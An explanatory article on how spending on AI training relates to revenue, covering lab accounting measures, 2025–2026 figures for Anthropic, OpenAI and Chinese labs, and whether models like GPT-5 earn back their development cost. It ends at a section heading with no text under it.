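# How spending on AI training follows revenue and expected returns

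## Where the money for training comes from and how it is counted

Large AI models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are produced by a long computation called a training run. Thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal settings to a vast body of text and other data. The companies that build the most capable models, usually known as AI labs, have no product until the run ends, so they must pay for training before they learn what customers will pay for the model.

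The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that the infrastructure the biggest labs are now planning will cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits and perhaps more than they could raise by themselves. The size of a training budget thus depends less on a lab's cash than on what the lab and its backers expect future models to earn. Much of the dispute about AI spending is about whether those expectations are sound.

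### The spending loop

AI labs spend money from investors and customers on compute, or computing capacity, which includes chips, the buildings that hold them and the power that runs them. Labs have to sign contracts for that capacity well ahead. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic typically does so 12 to 18 months in advance, and compares the company to an airline leasing aircraft. The airline starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it has passengers for them.

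When the capacity arrives, the lab uses part of it for research and training the next model, and the rest for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that a lab chooses the total amount of compute but demand settles the split. The stronger the demand, the less compute is left for research. A lab that trained all year and served nobody would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign compute deals for the following year. A lab that only served its existing model would fall behind its rivals and lose its customers.

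In a deliberately rough example from Amodei, 50 cents of each dollar spent on compute goes to inference and supports $1.50 of revenue, and the other 50 cents goes to training. That leaves a profit of 50 cents before wages and other costs. But Amodei also said that compute is growing about threefold a year. If the price of compute holds, a lab that keeps up with that pace needs three dollars the next year for each dollar it spent, and it has $1.50. The other $1.50 has to come from outside the lab, even though the lab is profitable.

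Revenue pays bills, and its growth also helps a lab persuade funders to provide the missing $1.50. Funders respond to that growth early. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI found that much of that debt was in place before revenue took off. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) argue in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that even a loss-making model demonstrates progress, which brings in customers and makes it easier to fund the next one.

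The loop is vulnerable, however, because the lab's payments for compute are largely fixed while its income varies. Anthropic told prospective shareholders this in the filing for its stock-market listing. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that the company needs significant revenue growth to meet its obligations, yet customers mostly pay by use and many have no long-term contract.

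### What counts as training

People use "the cost of training" for at least two quantities that differ by a factor of five or ten. The narrower one is the cost of the final training run, the computation that produces the model a lab releases. The wider one is research and development (R&D) spending, which is everything a lab spends on making new models, including final runs, the experiments that precede them, failed attempts, and researchers' pay.

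Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on R&D compute, excluding staff, at the three companies for which they could find data. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of one video model whose cost Denain and Wu could estimate only loosely. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. The sample is small, but the companies differ greatly in size and business, and final runs were a minority of R&D compute spending at all three.

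Press reports blur the distinction partly because the companies and their sources do. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. Epoch AI took this to mean all of the company's R&D compute, which is surely the sensible reading. If Anthropic's proportions resembled those of the three companies above, its final runs would have cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion, far less than the $4.1 billion a reader might mistake for the price of a model. The same chips can also be used for research one week and for serving customers the next, and Anthropic's accounts combine both uses in one line for compute and infrastructure. A headline figure for a lab's "compute bill" therefore usually covers both training and inference.

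### Reading a lab's accounts

The financial terms are easier to follow on a small example. Here is one year at an imaginary lab, in billions of dollars.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 |
| Inference | −4.0 |
| Gross profit | 6.0 |
| R&D: final training runs | −0.6 |
| R&D: experiments, failed attempts and other research compute | −4.4 |
| R&D: research staff | −2.0 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | −1.0 |
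| Operating loss | −2.0 |
| Revaluation of investors' convertible notes | −3.0 |
| Net loss | −5.0 |

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly inference. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, or 60% in this example. Sevilla and colleagues say 60% to 80% is typical for software companies and estimate that OpenAI's gross margin was about 30% in the last months of 2025. A decent gross margin means that each additional sale brings in more than it costs, but it doesn't mean that sales will ever cover the cost of developing a model.

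Gross margin also depends on how a lab classifies the cost of serving free users. Suppose $1.5 billion of the imaginary lab's inference spending goes to free users. If the lab counts this as marketing, because free use is how it finds paying customers, its gross margin rises to 75%, but its operating loss doesn't change. OpenAI's reported marketing spending appeared to rise sharply between 2024 and the first half of 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues suspect that only the later figure included inference for free users. They estimate that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025.

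Operating profit is what remains after R&D, sales and administration as well. The imaginary lab loses $2 billion on this measure.

The net loss is larger because it includes changes in the value of convertible notes, which have little to do with running the business. Labs have raised money through these notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. When a lab's valuation rises, the shares it owes become worth more, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

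Cash flow counts money when it is paid or received. Suppose the imaginary lab paid $0.5 billion of its wages in shares, which used no cash, and spent $1.5 billion on chips that start work next year, when their cost will begin to enter the income statement gradually. Starting from its $2 billion loss, the lab's cash flow is −2.0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −$3 billion. Journalists call negative cash flow "cash burn", as The Information did in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

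So three reporters could write that this lab lost $2 billion, $3 billion or $5 billion, and each would be right. Real coverage varies by more than that. For OpenAI's 2025, Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported a loss of about $38.5 billion, while TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gave a loss of $21 billion, which is $34 billion of spending less $13 billion of revenue. The figures for Anthropic's first half of 2026 differ even more. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), listed a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, with revaluations accounting for most of the difference. For the same six months, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found positive cash flow of $3.9 billion and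 called the company profitable.

The operating result is the best of these measures for judging whether training pays, since it includes R&D and leaves out the revaluations. But it still depends on how a lab obtains its computing. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more of the equipment directly, and Strauss and O'Reilly point out that accountants treat such leases more like an investment, spreading the cost over time. Two labs using identical chips could therefore report different profits for the same quarter.

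Run-rate revenue, another common measure, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If the imaginary lab took in $1.5 billion in December, its run-rate is $18 billion, even though it earned only $10 billion during the year. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a run-rate above $65 billion, which Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* distinguishes from revenue already earned. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to June had been roughly $20 billion. Revenue in the following quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the run-rate was a reasonable forecast. But a lab cannot have paid for last year's training with revenue it had not yet earned, so comparing its run-rate with a past year's costs makes its finances look better than they were.

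The revenue-to-compute ratio divides revenue by all spending on compute and infrastructure, for both training and inference. The imaginary lab has $10 billion of revenue and spends $9 billion on compute, so its ratio is about 1.1. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's ratio was 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio can be calculated without deciding which chips were used for research, but a low ratio may therefore mean either that customers are expensive to serve or that the lab is training something ambitious.

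### Customers, investors and suppliers

A lab can get the money for its next round of compute from customers, investors or suppliers. Customers' money carries the fewest obligations, because the lab owes them only a service. Investors buy shares or make loans. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Some chipmakers and cloud companies invest in labs, or promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if a lab stops paying, because a lab that grows will order more from them.

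Google has several overlapping roles in Anthropic's business. It supplies chips, guarantees some of the rent on Anthropic's data centres, and offers Claude models to its own cloud customers, while selling a competing model, Gemini. Strauss and O'Reilly object that Anthropic has not disclosed how much it pays each of the big cloud companies or how much it earns through each, though more than 40% of its revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how independent Anthropic's sources of money are of one another.

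Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta can pay for training large models with profits from their advertising businesses, without needing lenders or new shareholders to agree. Epoch AI says Google is useful as a guarantor in the credit market because it has a longer operating history and "more diversified sources of cash flow" than Anthropic. If revenue falls short, OpenAI or Anthropic must raise money on worse terms or cut its orders, while Google can keep funding a weak model for some time with income from search.

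Returns on training are harder to observe at Google and Meta. If a better Gemini keeps people using Google's search engine, the benefit shows up as advertising revenue, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that revenue a particular training run produced. The same goes for a Meta model that improves the choice of posts and advertisements on Instagram. This is one reason why so much of the public evidence about returns on training comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI.

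### Payback for a model, a company and an industry

Whether the spending makes sense is really three questions, and participants in the debate often answer one when someone has asked another.

A model pays back when its accumulated gross profit equals what the lab spent to develop it. That spending is hard to determine for a single model because experiments and failed attempts may serve several models at once. Sevilla and colleagues found no conceptually clean way to assign a share of OpenAI's R&D spending to one model.

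A lab pays back at the company level if its profits over the years cover everything it has spent, including spending on models that failed and models it has yet to release. This test avoids the allocation problem, but a growing lab is always paying for a successor model that hasn't earned anything yet, so an observer has to judge that successor's prospects.

The AI industry as a whole recovers its spending only if customers outside it pay enough to cover what all the labs spend and the chips and data centres built for them. Payments between companies in the industry do not count towards this. When a chipmaker invests a billion dollars in a lab and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker records a sale, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything.

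If the imaginary lab spent $3 billion developing the model that earned its $6 billion of gross profit, that model has earned back twice its development cost. The company still makes a loss because it is spending $7 billion on R&D for the model's successors. A lab can also recover all its spending while the industry as a whole does not, if it takes customers from rivals that spent just as much.

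## Training and compute spending compared with revenue at the leading labs

Detailed financial accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI became public in 2026. They show how much customers paid each company and how much it spent on compute for training and inference combined, but they do not give the cost of any single model.

The main source for Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, which it filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November to add third-quarter figures. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) notes that the half-year and quarterly figures are unaudited. TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026) gives full-year 2025 figures from a draft that leaked in September. The evidence for 2024 is weaker. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon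 Web Services* puts revenue at $400 million to $600 million, and AIgazine's *Anthropic projects lower infrastructure costs than OpenAI's* puts server spending at about six times revenue. The only figure for 2023 comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), by the Epoch AI researcher You.

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked audited accounts that Zitron reported and that the Financial Times verified, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes. The best figure for compute alone comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, he testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, which implies a little under $17 billion for 2025. The accounts are consistent with that figure, since close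 to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI took the figures for their revenue and compute spending from their prospectuses. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute | R&D | Revenue-to-compute ratio | Basis |
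|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | – | 0.43 | – | – | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.4–0.6 | 2.4–3.6 | – | about 0.17 | Leaks and internal projections |
| Anthropic, first half 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | – | 0.50 | Prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 4.1 (compute only) | 0.63 | Leaked draft; R&D from press reports |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.4 | – | 1.4 | Half-year less Q2 |
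| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.6 | – | 2.08 | Prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.9 | – | 1.72 | Amended prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | about 17 | about 15 | about 0.8 | Leaked audited revenue; compute from testimony; R&D estimated by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2026 | over 40 (run-rate, July) | 50 (planned) | – | about 0.8 | Press reports; testimony |
| MiniMax, Q1–Q3 2025 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.142 (compute only) | 0.29 | Prospectus |
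| Z.ai, first half 2025 | 0.027 | 0.192 | 0.183 (compute only) | 0.14 | Prospectus |

### Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while its compute spending grew 3.8-fold. In early 2025 the company spent two dollars on compute for each dollar of revenue, but by the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was more than twice its compute spending.

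*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives two figures for Anthropic's sales per dollar of infrastructure spending at the end of 2025, $0.67 and $0.69. Subtracting the first half from the leaked totals for 2025 gives about $0.69 for the second half, but those totals are too coarsely rounded to rule out $0.67. On either figure, Anthropic was still spending nearly $1.50 on compute for each dollar of revenue, and within one quarter its revenue exceeded its compute spending.

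Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on R&D compute in six months, exceeding the $4.1 billion that The Information reported for all of 2025. By that estimate, it also earned $16.3 billion of revenue with less than $3 billion of inference compute. In Amodei's rough example, a lab spends half of each dollar of compute on serving customers and earns $1.50 in revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a third of each dollar on serving customers and earned $1.82.

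In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and its compute spending by almost 80%, so the ratio of revenue to compute spending fell to 1.72. Anthropic attributes the fall to buying $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones. It plans to replace this capacity as data centres that others run on its behalf come into service. Dina relays TechCrunch's view that the dip is more likely to be temporary than lasting.

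The explanation holds only if the markup on short-term capacity was roughly 50%. To keep the ratio at 2.08, Anthropic would have had to spend about $8.2 billion on compute in the quarter, $1.7 billion less than it did. For the markup to account for that difference, the same short-term capacity would have had to cost about $3.3 billion under long contracts. A markup that large is possible in a market this tight, but Anthropic has given no figure. Lower customer prices explain a little of the fall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and adding that back raises the ratio only to just under 1.8. If the markup was smaller than 50%, the rest of the fall came from capacity that Anthropic gave to research or had not yet filled with paying customers.

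Press accounts also differ on the quarter's profit margin. Mowshowitz cited an early Bloomberg figure of 11% on an adjusted basis, but the amended prospectus gives 15%. The components support the later figure. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, a margin of −3%. Adding back $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations and $1.1 billion of pay in shares gives an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The adjusted margin had been −13% in the first quarter and 19% in the second, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

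### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was almost three times Anthropic's, but it covered only 38% of OpenAI's costs, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D that year, more than its total revenue.

Figures for 2026 are less complete. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run-rate tripled in a year, from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion. In an August 2026 headline, Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue growth at only 18%, a rate that would not quite double revenue in a year. If OpenAI's revenue for all of 2026 is about $40 billion and it spends the planned $50 billion on compute, the ratio of revenue to compute spending will be 0.8, almost the same as in 2025.

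Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending, while OpenAI's revenue and compute spending have grown at about the same rate. You calculates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with that estimate. Its spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualised $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of about 90-fold in about three years, or a little over fourfold a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose ninefold over 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion, and a further sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026.

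Part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking a larger rival, so You and Bye also add the two companies' revenues together. They find that combined run-rate revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Even on this measure, revenue has recently grown at least as fast as compute spending.

The labs' computing capacity grows faster than their spending, because each new generation of chips does more work per dollar and per unit of electricity. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company will reach 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre power by the end of 2026. It expects this 2.5- to 3-fold increase in power to multiply computing capacity by about four.

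### Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese labs

Google and Meta pay for training out of their advertising profits, so no ratio of spending to revenue exists for their labs, and outsiders can only estimate how much compute the labs use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google divides its chips among the lab, customers who rent them, and its other AI products, and doesn't publish the split. The central estimate puts DeepMind, which has no separately reported revenue, narrowly behind OpenAI, which had $13 billion in revenue.

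Total capital spending is public but too broad to use as a measure of training spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected AI spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and noted that some of it is for securing power and buildings for later years. Much of the capacity will also serve other companies' models.

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had run-rate revenue below $1 billion before the merger, according to You and Bye, yet Epoch AI ranks it as probably fifth in the world by compute. In October 2026 SpaceX reported its first profit as a listed company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to its AI business. Some of that business's income comes from Anthropic, a competitor, which agreed in May to rent servers from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. A profit in SpaceX's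 AI business is therefore weak evidence that revenue from its own models covers the cost of training them.

MiniMax and Z.ai look much like Anthropic did in 2024. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, against $27 million of revenue. The gap was narrower at MiniMax, which spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference over nine months, against $53 million of revenue. Both companies spent much less on inference than on research because customers had barely begun to use their models. The Chinese market as a whole is still small. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

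### What distorts the comparison

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use a lab's model and Amazon keeps $25. A lab that books the sale gross records $100 of revenue and a $25 cost, while a lab that books it net records $75 of revenue. Profit is the same either way, but revenue and any ratio that uses it differ. According to You and Bye, Anthropic books such sales gross and OpenAI books them net, which makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI. Accountants treat a sale as gross if the lab is the principal, selling its own service through the cloud company, and as net if the cloud company is the seller and pays the lab a share. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would examine Anthropic's choice closely.

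Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept a quarter of each sale, which is only a guess, booking revenue net of their share would lower Anthropic's second-quarter ratio from 2.08 to about 1.8, still more than double OpenAI's. Booking OpenAI's sales gross would also narrow the gap, because it would raise OpenAI's ratio. The size of that increase depends on how much of the use of OpenAI's models is sold by Microsoft.

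Free users probably matter more, because so much of OpenAI's inference goes to them. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so customers pay for a larger share of its inference. OpenAI's ratio is lower partly because it serves a very large free audience, from which it hopes to earn money later through subscriptions and advertising. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects chatbot advertising to bring in $100 billion by 2030.

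Pay in shares does not affect the revenue-to-compute ratio, but it greatly reduces profit. It made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion staff costs in the third quarter. An adjusted margin excludes pay in shares, so it leaves out almost two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs. Existing shareholders bear the cost of this pay because they end up owning a smaller share of the company.

Net losses are the least useful measure of training spending because they consist mostly of revaluations. Revaluations made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026. Most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss came from the convertible notes, as Nolan explains. Rubio-Licht attributed that loss largely to computing costs, but those are all included in the operating loss, which was only $567 million. Cape Fear Advisors put OpenAI's 2025 net loss at $60.4 billion,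 far above the figure Zitron reported.

Switching from renting computing to buying chips also distorts the ratio, because companies spread the cost of the chips over several years. This shift is only beginning. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented so far. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes long-term cloud contracts as OpenAI's main source of compute, and Tully found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital items in the first half of 2026. Anthropic now intends to buy some of its chips, which could raise its ratio for a while simply because part of the cost would move into later years.

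### Whether spending leads revenue or follows it

Spending clearly came before revenue at first. Anthropic's 2024 bill was about six times its revenue, so it can't have been a response to sales. More than half of the $5.6 billion in cash it used that year went on a single payment for access to data centres, according to a report that Where's Your Ed At quotes. Anthropic also underestimated how fast its revenue would grow. Its internal forecast at the start of 2026 had revenue growing about fourfold that year, according to reporting by The Information cited in gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026). Revenue in the first nine months alone was $33.2 billion, seven times the total for 2025.

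Since then, Anthropic's compute spending has also followed its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 144% and compute spending by roughly 64%. In the next quarter, compute spending grew faster than revenue. The high ratio of revenue to compute spending in the second quarter was partly due to a shortage of compute. In April, Kim described heavy users reaching their limits after a few prompts because the companies could not serve everyone who wanted to pay. Anthropic then bought about half of its third-quarter compute at short notice and at a premium, which suggests that it was responding to demand rather than following a fixed plan.

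OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion on training and running models in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Kim cites. If OpenAI's share was the $50 billion that Brockman mentioned, Anthropic expected to spend about $15 billion. It had already spent $18.8 billion by the end of September.

A few quarters of data from one company are not enough to prove that revenue caused the extra spending. Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in late May, just before its compute bill jumped, and better models could have attracted both customers and investors. Still, investors' money seems to have paid for a fairly small share of Anthropic's compute so far. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still holds $131 billion, so it has used about $10 billion. Its compute since the start of 2025 has cost more than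 $26 billion. Most of the rest came from customers, and the unspent money helps Anthropic persuade suppliers and lenders to commit to much larger orders for later years.

OpenAI's compute and revenue have both roughly tripled, so its annual figures don't show which rose first. Customers paid for 38% of its costs in 2025, and investors and suppliers covered the rest. OpenAI could keep spending at that rate only as long as they expected its later models to earn far more.

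## Whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced

An AI lab can lose money every year even if each of its models is a good investment. Amodei has argued that AI companies are in this position, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made similar claims. If they are right, labs lose money because they are growing, and the losses will end once new models stop costing so much more than old ones. Otherwise, a lab's models would not earn back their cost even if the lab stopped growing.

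### Amodei's example

Amodei set out the idea in a 2025 conversation with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Dubach quotes the numbers in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the next one. In billions of dollars, the lab's accounts look like this:

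| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Spending on the next model | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2.0 | 10.0 | −8.0 |

Every model on sale has brought in twice what it cost, yet the lab's yearly loss grows from $100 million to $8 billion. Amodei suggests thinking of each model as a separate company. While one earns its profit, the lab is starting another that needs ten times the investment.

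Inference costs can turn the profit in his example into a loss, though he left them out and suggested they wouldn't change the basic picture. A model that cost $100 million and brings in $200 million earns back its cost only if the lab keeps at least half of that revenue after paying to serve customers. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI kept about 30% late in 2025. Anthropic was projecting about 40% at the time. At those margins, the model would return $60 million to $80 million of its $100 million cost.

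When Amodei returned to the subject with Patel in February 2026, he included inference and assumed much more revenue. In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, leaving $2 billion after both costs. The lab meanwhile spends $10 billion on the next model and loses $7 billion overall. Amodei stressed that these were stylised numbers and not Anthropic's. The model's profitability is less sensitive to the assumptions in this version. Even with a gross margin of 35% instead of 75%, the model would return $1.4 billion on its $1 billion training cost.

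### When every model pays back and the company loses money

Both examples follow from one condition. Suppose each generation of models costs g times as much as the one before, and returns k times its own cost, after inference, in the period that follows. If the last generation cost C, the lab now receives kC from it and spends gC on its successor:

cash flow = kC − gC = C × (k − g)

A model pays back its cost when k is greater than 1, but the company makes money only when k is greater than g. If k is between 1 and g, every model pays back and the company still loses money. In Amodei's 2025 example, k is 2 (ignoring inference) and g is 10, so the lab loses eight dollars for each dollar the last generation cost. In the February version, k is 3 and g is still 10, so the lab loses seven dollars.

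The losses end when g falls below k. In the 2025 example, the $10 billion model would bring in $20 billion in 2026. The lab's profit or loss that year would depend on how much it spends on the next model.

| g in 2026 | Spending on the next model | Cash flow in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | −80 |
| 3 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | +10 |

Slower growth in spending doesn't reduce the loss immediately. With g at 3, the lab loses $10 billion, more than the year before, because it is now tripling a much larger sum. But if spending stops growing, the lab makes a profit of $10 billion in a single year, more than its earlier losses combined, which total $8.9 billion.

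Amodei expects g to fall. He thinks the economy might grow by 10% to 20% a year even with very capable AI, so compute cannot keep tripling every year. Labs would then spend about the same on each new model as on the last, and improvements would come from better algorithms. g is already well below 10, because compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and labs replace their models more than once a year. If costs grow fourfold a year and a generation lasts six months, g is 2. But a shorter generation also gives each model less time to earn revenue, which lowers k.

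Amodei told Collison that the growth could end in two ways. Models might become too large to scale further, leaving "a large, very profitable business". Or they might stop getting better, in which case the lab would have spent a lot on its newest model for nothing, and the business would return to its earlier size. In the example, the $10 billion model would then sell no better than the $1 billion one, and the lab would still take in $2 billion a year. Even if it never trained another model and inference was free, it would need about four and a half years to recover its $8.9 billion.

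The outcomes differ so much because most of the money is always in the newest model. That model accounts for 90% of everything the lab has ever spent on models when g is 10, and two-thirds when g is 3. A record of profitable models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the lab will recover its money, because that depends mostly on the newest model, which has not yet earned anything.

There is also no reason for k to stay the same from one generation to the next. If costs rise tenfold, revenue must also rise tenfold to keep k at 2. Amodei describes the returns to training compute as logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute produces an improvement of about the same size. Customers' total spending would have to rise tenfold with each such improvement. Anthropic's customers have come close to this. By Amodei's account, the company's annualised revenue grew about tenfold in both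 2024 and 2025. Since its compute spending grew much more slowly, k must have been rising.

### What GPT-5 earned and what it cost

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue or costs for single models, so they treated everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship as one bundle. The bundle includes GPT-5.1, the older GPT-4o, ChatGPT and sales to software developers. The period ends on 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. They ended it there because GPT-5.2 had more recent training data and reportedly a new architecture, so it may not have been a version of the same model.

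They estimated revenue by assuming steady exponential growth from July, OpenAI's first month above $1 billion, to December, when it took in about $1.7 billion. That gives roughly $1.5 billion a month and $6 billion for the whole period. They based inference costs on a reported gross margin of 33% for 2025, which implies that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on running its models that year. They allocated this cost in proportion to revenue and added a little for servers and networking, which put the bundle's inference cost at just over $4 billion.

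The result is a gross profit of about $2 billion and a gross margin of about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval from 25% to 45%. The first version of the study, published in January 2026, put the margin at about 50%, but the inference cost was revised upward in March after new information. The study allocates the year's inference cost in proportion to revenue, so the margin is OpenAI's average for 2025 applied to four months. If GPT-5 was much cheaper or more expensive to run than earlier models, the estimate would not show it. OpenAI's gross margin in 2024 was 40%, based on figures reported by The Information, so the margin had not been improving.

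Other running costs used up the gross profit, so OpenAI roughly broke even on the bundle before any R&D. The study puts these costs at $1 billion for staff who work on the products, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for legal, office and administrative expenses. Microsoft also reportedly receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or about $1.2 billion for the period. The study leaves this out because how two companies divide the proceeds doesn't affect whether AI models in general can be profitable.

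To work out how much GPT-5 had to earn back, they estimated OpenAI's 2025 R&D spending at $15 billion. That total consisted of $8.3 billion for research compute, $4.6 billion for research staff, about $1 billion for data, and another $1 billion for offices and other computing. They then assumed that work on GPT-5 began only after OpenAI released o3, an earlier model built for step-by-step reasoning, on 16 April. Because OpenAI's spending was rising during the year, the period from then to 7 August accounted for about 35% of the total, or roughly $5 billion.

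GPT-5 thus earned $2 billion of gross profit against $5 billion of R&D, which makes k about 0.4. It was the flagship for four months, and at $0.5 billion a month it would have needed ten to break even. OpenAI's gross profit was about $0.6 billion in December and $0.7 billion in February 2026, and if GPT-5 had remained the flagship and earned those amounts, it would have broken even after eight or nine months. That estimate is optimistic, because GPT-5.2 presumably accounted for some of the growth after December.

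Even at a 70% margin, which is normal for a software company, $6 billion of revenue would have left $4.2 billion, less than the R&D cost. To earn back that cost, GPT-5 would have had to stay in use longer or bring in far more revenue before it was replaced.

Counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same generation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. OpenAI made about $2 billion of gross profit in GPT-5.2's first three months as the default model, which brings the total to $4 billion. But if GPT-5.2 took two months' worth of R&D to develop, the total cost rises to over $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought three more months might be enough to break even, but at February's rate it would have taken more than four.

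They don't find the loss alarming, since investors in fast-growing companies expect to wait for profits. They mention Uber, which ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. The comparison is loose, because Uber was still running much the same service when it became profitable, while OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 as its flagship by Christmas.

### Which research belongs to which model

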